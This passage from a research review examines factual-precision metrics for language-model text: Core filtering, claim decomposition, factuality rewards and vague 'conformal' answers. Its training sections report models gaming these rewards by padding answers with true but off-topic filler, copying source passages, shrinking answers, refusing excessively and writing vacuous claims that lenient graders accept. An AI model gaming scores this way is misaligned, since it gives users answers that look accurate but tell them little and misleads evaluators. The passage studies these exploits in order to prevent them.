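| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, FActScore with R-ND | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
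| Geography, VeriScore | 78.7 → 76.9 | 67.4 → 5.1 | 78.9 → 12.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

With Core, ordinary text scores highest in every row. The margin is narrowest with R-ND, where ordinary biographies score 4.7 points higher than uninformative ones, compared with 13.4 points under FActScore's own decomposition. The researchers report these averages without margins of error, so it isn't clear how reliable the smaller gap is.

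In the VeriScore row, unlike the others, uninformative text scored below ordinary text even without Core, and repetitive text scored only about the same as ordinary text. A base metric that extracts claims more selectively already removes part of the problem.

Core lowered the score of GPT-2's uninformative biographies from 82.2% to 0.7%. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4% even without Core, perhaps because a model has to produce a correct fact about someone before repeating it can raise the score.

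Scores near zero probably occur because a text counts as zero when Core removes all its subclaims, leaving nothing to average. A low score with Core can therefore mean either that a text is wrong or that it says too little for any subclaims to remain.

The researchers also tested padding mixed into real content. They took Mistral's ordinary biographies, extracted the supported subclaims, had GPT-3.5 falsify about half of them, and had GPT-4o merge the results into new summaries. The FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7%. Adding uninformative sentences then raised it steadily. Six were enough to exceed the clean biographies' score, and ten brought it to 57.0%. With Core, the corrupted biographies started at 41.0% and reached only 42.2% after ten sentences, well below the clean score of 49.6%. Repetitive sentences had almost the same effect, bringing the score to 56.2% without Core and 43.0% with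 it. In culture and entertainment, where the clean score was much higher, it took 50 uninformative sentences to exceed it.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

None of these experiments compares Core's scores with human judgements of factual precision. Jiang and colleagues argue that such judgements are hard to collect because annotators have to work from vague instructions or from a language model's own decomposition. They instead test that padding does not raise the score. This is a reasonable requirement, but a crude filter that gave zero to any text with many trivial sentences could also meet it. The tests show that Core penalises padding, but not that 49.6% is a better estimate than 54.0% for ordinary biographies.

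A small study in the final version of the paper comes closest to a human check. One annotator rated 40 ordinary texts. Core had removed few subclaims from half of them and many from the other half. Average repetitiveness was 2.80 in the first group and 2.85 in the second, a total difference of one rating point across 20 texts. Triviality differed slightly more, at 1.50 and 1.70. The researchers describe this as a good correlation, but the differences are too small to support that.

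Scores for individual texts can also change much more than the average. Core changed the average score for ordinary geographic texts by less than 2 points, but the researchers report a difference of more than 80% for one ordinary text about North Sentinel Island. That text's 80 subclaims included both "The Sentinelese is a group of people" and "The Sentinelese are a people", and fragments like "Despite the risks."

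The padding was also easy for Core to detect. The hand-written examples used to produce the uninformative texts include statements that a person exists, can breathe, has certain abilities and is known to somebody. All four have close counterparts among the nine bleached claims. Good results on such text don't show how well Core handles trivia that the bleached claims don't cover. The tests in other domains help somewhat, since their padding can't all consist of these statements about people.

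No one trained the padding models against Core itself, either. A model that learned to exploit it might write that Marie Curie was born before 1900, that she was born in an odd-numbered year, and that her surname has five letters. These claims are true, none follows from another, and a claim with a probability of 0.5 still has a weight of 0.69, so Core would probably keep them all. The researchers acknowledge that Core can't prevent every way of gaming the score.

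Core also depends on its NLI models. The researchers tried three models for the pairwise test, and the resulting scores for individual texts correlated at 0.98 or higher. That is reassuring, but the models had overlapping training data, the texts were ordinary ones in which Core changes little, and the researchers did not vary the UNLI model that sets the weights.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested the NLI model that was later tuned on UNLI ratings for Core. They used it to judge whether 80 extracted claims followed from their source sentences, and its labels differed from human labels on 32 of them. Adding the surrounding context reduced this to 12. In one case, the source sentence stated that "it" was not implemented until 1998, and the model did not label this as support for a claim naming the programming language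 Plankalkül. Core checks faithfulness with a different NLI model but makes the same kind of comparison, so it could reject good subclaims for the same reason.

### How decomposition changes the score

Core filters the claims that the decomposition step produces, and that step can change the score considerably by itself. Wanner and colleagues, who include Jiang and Van Durme, applied several decomposition methods to the same biographies, which 12 language models wrote about 500 people. The table shows four of the methods and four of the models.

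| Decomposition method | Subclaims per biography | GPT-4 (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Alpaca 65B (%) | InstructGPT (%) | Average of all 12 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 43.6 | 35.3 |
| R-ND | 43.5 | 51.1 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 40.1 | 33.0 |
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 54.8 | 51.4 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 33.0 |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 35.6 | 36.8 | 36.5 | 31.5 | 24.1 |

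The text is the same in each row, but GPT-4's score ranges from 35.6% to 55.9%. InstructGPT is slightly ahead of Alpaca 65B with the WiCE prompt but behind it with the other three methods, and ChatGPT beats GPT-4 only with PredPatt. An evaluator can therefore change which model scores higher by choosing a different method, just as they can by changing the number of bins in ECE.

PredPatt is the least reliable of the four methods. It extracts phrases from a sentence's grammatical structure, and a language model then turns them into full sentences. From a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's degrees, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree." Only 86% of its subclaims followed from the original sentences, compared with at least 96% for the other three. Wanner and colleagues recommend removing unfaithful subclaims, as Core's first constraint does when $p=1$. But removing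 them raised PredPatt's average only to 27.6% and the FActScore prompt's to 38.0%, so most of the gap between the two remained.

R-ND stands for Russellian and neo-Davidsonian, after two theories of how to break statements into their simplest parts. Each subclaim should give one property of a thing or one relation between two things. The researchers decomposed 21 example sentences this way by hand and used the results to prompt a language model. R-ND was the only automatic method they tested that separated the two adjectives in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's "suspenseful and thrilling" films.

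Wanner and colleagues favour R-ND because it produces the most subclaims that follow from the original text, 42.3 per biography against 31.7 for the FActScore prompt. A method could raise this count, which they call DecompScore, by listing the same fact twice, as it could with factual precision. They therefore also examine the subclaims by hand, but only for two sentences.

Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that splitting text into finer claims is better, because there is no natural point to stop. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim about each state, but it can also yield "California exists". A thorough enough decomposition method therefore produces bleached claims from a text that contained none.

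Claimify first removes content that no one could verify, such as opinions and advice. It then looks for ambiguous wording and discards the sentence if the context doesn't settle the meaning. Finally, it extracts claims from what remains. On 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, Claimify produced 12,406 claims, of which 99.0% followed from the text. SAFE's method produced 22,786 claims (96.6%) and VeriScore's produced 7,420 (99.2%). VeriScore captured only 56% of the verifiable information, compared with 88% for Claimify.

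Claimify and Core solve different problems. Claimify can discard an opinion that Core might keep as an improbable claim, but it extracts claims one sentence at a time, so it cannot remove a fact repeated elsewhere in the answer. The more recent *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) checks for repetition during decomposition. It gives a set of subclaims a uniqueness score of 0 if any of them restates another, though its examples concern the subclaims of a single sentence.

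The best decomposition method may also depend on the rest of the process. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) points out that the same method can improve results with one verification model and not with another. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025), in *DnDScore*, found that scores also change with how an evaluator adds missing context to subclaims and verifies them. Factual precision scores are therefore comparable only if the same procedure produced them, including whether it used Core.

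## What happens when models are trained or rewritten to score higher

Padding the Marie Curie biography with trivial statements raised its factual precision but left her birthplace wrong. Replacing "born in Kraków" with the vaguer "born in Poland" also raises the score, from 4/5 to 5/5, and removes the error. Naming only the country is reasonable if the model can't reliably identify the city, but less so if it can. "Born somewhere" would also score 5/5 but wouldn't tell the reader where she was born.

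These differences matter more once developers use the score to train models, because training favours whatever raises the score most easily.

### Training against a factuality score

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used factual precision as a reward for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning: the model writes several answers to a prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If VeriScore finds $F$ supported claims among $T$, a correctly formatted answer earns

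$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{I}[\text{a judge prefers the answer}]$$

The fraction is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The logarithm rewards detail. The last term, for relevance, adds $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model. The researchers varied the weights and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table gives averages over six sets of prompts.

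| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Wins against original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu=0.1$) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.01$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three ($\lambda=0.1$, $\mu=0.1$) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

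The model with the highest precision won the fewest comparisons. It had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

The relevance term reduces the benefit of such padding but doesn't remove it. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are supported, the precision term is 8/11, or 0.73. Adding ten true statements about immigration law raises it to 18/21, or 0.86. That gain of 0.13 is larger than the 0.1 the model loses if the judge stops preferring its answer. In practice, the relevance term still brought the win rate above 50%, as judged by GPT-4o, although the study has no human judgements to confirm this.

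Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found a similar problem when they trained another open model, Qwen3-8B, on VeriScore. The share of incorrect claims in its long answers fell from 61.9% to 40.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat answers, also fell, from 54.7 to 42.2. Some answers included true but irrelevant claims, and others replaced useful detail with broad, trivially true statements.

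Their alternative gives no partial credit. An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise, so padding an answer that contains an error doesn't raise its reward. With this reward, the share of incorrect claims fell to 37.5% and the AlpacaEval score stayed at 53.9. The average biography went from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only went from 8.8 to 8.6, so most of the claims the model dropped were incorrect.

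A model can also exploit an all-or-nothing reward by giving very short answers, which seldom contradict anything. A KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, is meant to prevent this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made the penalty too weak in one experiment, the model produced brief, uninformative answers. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to say "I don't know" to 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions. Its accuracy on the ones it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Most of the questions it declined were ones it would have got wrong, so this safer way of answering also serves the reader.

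In an independent check, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits from factuality training. They reproduced five published methods, including that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, and compared them on one base model. None gave a substantial improvement. They also counted filler claims, meaning claims that the evidence supports but that don't address the prompt. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model responded that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, whose maximum is just under 1. That model had been trained without the relevance term. In another biography, VeriScore separately credited two claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, although they differed only in using "a" or "an".

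Filler appeared in 36% of the biographies from the model trained on Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' reward, but the training may not have caused it, since the rate was as high as 46% for other methods. Discounting irrelevant claims also lowered the untrained model's precision more (from 35.1% to 28.3%) than the trained model's (from 34.2% to 30.1%). Amatya and colleagues do show that the reward rises with the amount of filler, and a longer run might exploit this more, since they used only about a tenth of the original training. The filler counts are probably too high, because a language model decided which claims were irrelevant, and where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed only 55% of those decisions.

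### Copying, and what happens when a penalty stops it

Models that answer from supplied documents can score well even more easily, by copying. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of their sentences that retrieved passages support, and a sentence copied from a passage is almost certain to pass. The table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned under this reward, and under two common defences, on a set of ambiguous questions called ASQA.

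| Training | Reward (%) | Text copied (%) | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Exact match with reference answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 73.5 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8 | 13.7 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| With penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 36.9 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

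Training on the reward alone produced short answers made mostly of copied text. Adding a KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but the answers became less informative and refusals more than doubled. Penalising copying directly reduced it, but the model then refused nearly two-thirds of the questions. Every trained version earned a higher reward than the untrained model but matched fewer reference answers.

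Pham and colleagues cite Core for the finding that trivial claims inflate factuality scores. They call a sentence vacuous if their checker accepts it when given the question without the passages. For a question about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous. This test is similar to Core's comparison with bleached claims, but it uses the question as the baseline, so nobody has to write a list of such claims for each domain.

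Their own reward credits a sentence only if it isn't copied, isn't vacuous and is supported by the passages. It also compares each sentence with the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence can't benefit from being in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the error rate in sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. The test for vacuous sentences contributed to these improvements. When the researchers removed it for Qwen3.5-9B, the vacuous share rose from 13.3% to 19.1%, and the error rate on one dataset of expert questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

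The reward gives credit only for written sentences, so the trained models refuse less often, even when the passages don't contain the answer. In those cases, the judge preferred the original model's refusal.

### Which of these exploits Core would catch

Judging from its design, Core would probably stop some of these exploits, though this is untested. It would merge the two claims about Beavers being a community leader, since each entails the other. It should also remove statements that are true of nearly anyone.

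Off-topic facts are harder for Core to filter out. A specific rule of immigration law, for example, is improbable given only that a person exists, so Core would treat it as informative and keep it. Core's optional relevance factor could reduce the weight of such claims, but only if relevance could be judged reliably, which the human check by Amatya and colleagues suggests is difficult. Core would not detect copying at all, because a copied fact is as informative as the same fact in new words. It also would not penalize cutting an answer down to one specific, correct claim, which still scores 100%.

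A brief literature search found no study that trained a model with a Core-adjusted reward. The experiments with copying give a reason to expect that such a model would learn another shortcut, because each penalty on one kind of easy sentence led to more of another kind.

### Making a claim vaguer until it is safe

In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (NeurIPS 2025), Jiang, Liu and Van Durme propose that a model be deliberately vague when it is unsure. Suppose a model thinks the largest city in the United States is Los Angeles but isn't sure. It could say "possibly Los Angeles" or refuse to answer. They would instead have it say "a coastal city", which is true whether the questioner means population (New York) or area (Sitka, Alaska).

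They justify this with the philosophical idea that a claim is the set of possible worlds where it is true. A vaguer claim is true in more worlds, so it is less likely to be false in the actual one. Refusing to answer is the extreme case, because it rules out no worlds.

The method has five steps.

1. Sample many answers to the question from the model. The experiments used 100.
2. Group answers that mean the same thing, and count each group.
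3. Start with the largest group and add others one or more at a time, choosing those most similar to the groups already included. This gives a series of nested sets.
4. For each set, have a language model write a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the rest.
5. Use questions with known answers to choose a threshold, which is the number of sampled answers a set must contain. For a new question, use the claim for the smallest set that reaches it.

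In an invented example, a model answers the question "When did Brexit happen?" 100 times, saying 2020 in 45 answers, 2016 in 35 and 2019 in 20. The threshold is 60 answers. The largest group, 2020, is too small, so the method adds the most similar group, 2019, even though 2016 is more common. The set now contains 65 answers, and the claim might be "Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020." A threshold of 40 would have left the answer at "2020", and a threshold of 70 would have required all three years, giving something like "between 2016 and 2020".

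| Set | Sampled answers covered | Possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | Brexit happened in 2020. |
| 2020, 2019 | 65 | Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020. |
| 2020, 2019, 2016 | 100 | Brexit happened between 2016 and 2020. |

Jiang and colleagues add groups by similarity because this makes the claims easier to write. Adding them by frequency would have paired 2020 with 2016, and no natural phrase covers those two years without including 2019.

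The prompt for writing the claims presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken, because the language model otherwise tended to ignore answers it recognized as false. One of the authors checked about 50 of the claims by hand. They included 91% of the intended answers, and 81% of the answers they included were intended.

### What the guarantee promises

A set that contains 65 of 100 sampled answers does not have a 65% chance of being right, because a model can repeat the same mistake many times. The method therefore tests each possible threshold $\lambda$ on the calibration questions, using a statistical procedure called Learn-Then-Test. Let $R(\lambda)$ be the expected share of wrong answers on new questions at that threshold, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest share the user will accept. The procedure keeps a threshold only if the data give strong enough evidence against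 $R(\lambda)>\epsilon$. The guarantee for a chosen threshold is

$$P\bigl(R(\lambda)\le\epsilon\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha$$

The probability here concerns the draw of calibration questions. With $\epsilon=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.1$, at least 90% of random calibration sets would lead to a threshold at which no more than 60% of new answers are wrong. (The loss function printed in the paper gives 1 to an acceptable answer, which appears to be reversed, since a low risk should mean few errors.)

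This guarantee holds even if the grouping and rewriting steps make mistakes, because the test checks only whether the final claims are right. But it applies to the average over questions like those in the calibration set, not to any single answer. It also depends on how the grader judges correctness, and it does not require the claims to be informative.

The guaranteed accuracy can also be low. For SimpleQA, a set of short questions chosen because GPT-4 found them hard, the earlier preprint of *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) used error limits from 55% to 95%, which correspond to guaranteed accuracies from 45% down to 5%.

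### Results on questions and biographies

Jiang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had GPT-4o write the vaguer claims. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, accuracy rose as the claims became less specific, and it stayed within the guaranteed range, close to the lower limit. They take this closeness as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers. It shows that the thresholds were no more cautious than necessary, but a set of answers can have the right average accuracy and still include many trivially true ones.

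They also compared the method with refusing the questions the model was least confident about. Vague answers were much more accurate on SimpleQA, and refusing more often did not steadily improve accuracy on Natural Questions. The comparison matches the share of questions refused with the average share of sampled answers that the vague claims cover, so refusing 60% of questions counts as the same sacrifice as giving claims that cover 60% of the samples. A user might not see these as equal.

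The paper reports that a small model can outperform GPT-4o on SimpleQA by answering less specifically, but the two models were graded differently. GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% came from a grader that expected the specific answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues changed the grader to accept any consistent generalisation. The changed grader is instructed to accept "Something" when the correct answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question asks for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A model could get a perfect score this way without having learned any of the facts being tested. GPT-4o would probably also have scored higher with the lenient grader. The small model also had help from GPT-4o, which wrote its vaguer claims.

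The researchers used the probability model from *Always Tell Me The Odds* to measure how much information was lost in the vague answers. A claim counts as more informative if it is less probable given the question, much as in Core's weights. Informativeness fell steadily as the threshold rose, so users can choose how much detail to give up for accuracy. Simply telling Llama to be less specific worked worse. According to the preprint, Llama tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of the confidence level the prompt requested.

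Sampling 100 answers for every claim takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to do the rewriting in one step, using 3,770 rewrites from the two question sets. They applied the trained model to subclaims from biographies, at four levels of required confidence from "guess" to "certain". FActScore rose with the required confidence, and the trained versions followed the levels more closely than the untrained model. The formal guarantee doesn't apply to this experiment, because the calibration questions weren't biographies.

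The evaluation verified only subclaims that had passed through Core, but the paper does not state whether Core ran before or after the rewriting. The order could affect the result, because Core could have removed some empty rewrites if it ran afterwards. If it ran first, it filtered the original, specific claims, and any empty rewrites would have counted as supported.

### Vague claims that no longer answer the question

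Some rewrites contained almost no information. One subclaim in the preprint gives Miguel Díaz's date of birth as May 8, 1994. At the "somewhat confident" level, the rewriter changed this to "born in the year 1994", which follows from the original and still rules out every other year. At the "confident" level, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". This doesn't follow from the original, because nothing about May 8 makes it an unusual birthday, and a fact-checker would struggle to verify it.

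The NeurIPS version omits this example but has similar ones. The number of one-day internationals that the cricketer Carl Rackemann played becomes "a positive integer". A claim that the poet Zia Fatehabadi used a device called the *radif* in his ghazals becomes a statement that the *radif* is a traditional feature of classical Urdu poetry. This statement no longer mentions the poet and is filler like the facts about immigration law, though no reward for padding produced it.

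Deleting an uncertain claim would avoid such results, but it would also discard whatever the model does know. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026), which also adjusts how specific each claim is, cites a method called Selective Abstraction as evidence that vaguer wording can work better than deletion in long answers.

Whether a vague answer is honest also depends on how confident the model was. In the Brexit example, a model that gave 2020 in 90 of its 100 answers would keep "2020" at the threshold of 60, so the method does not hide knowledge that the model gives consistently. But it also keeps consistent errors. A model that gave the same wrong year in all 100 answers would state that year at any threshold.

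"Born in 1994" and "born on some day" count equally toward factual precision, so an evaluator who accepts vague answers also needs to measure how much those answers rule out. Jiang and colleagues measured this for the two question sets but not for the biographies.
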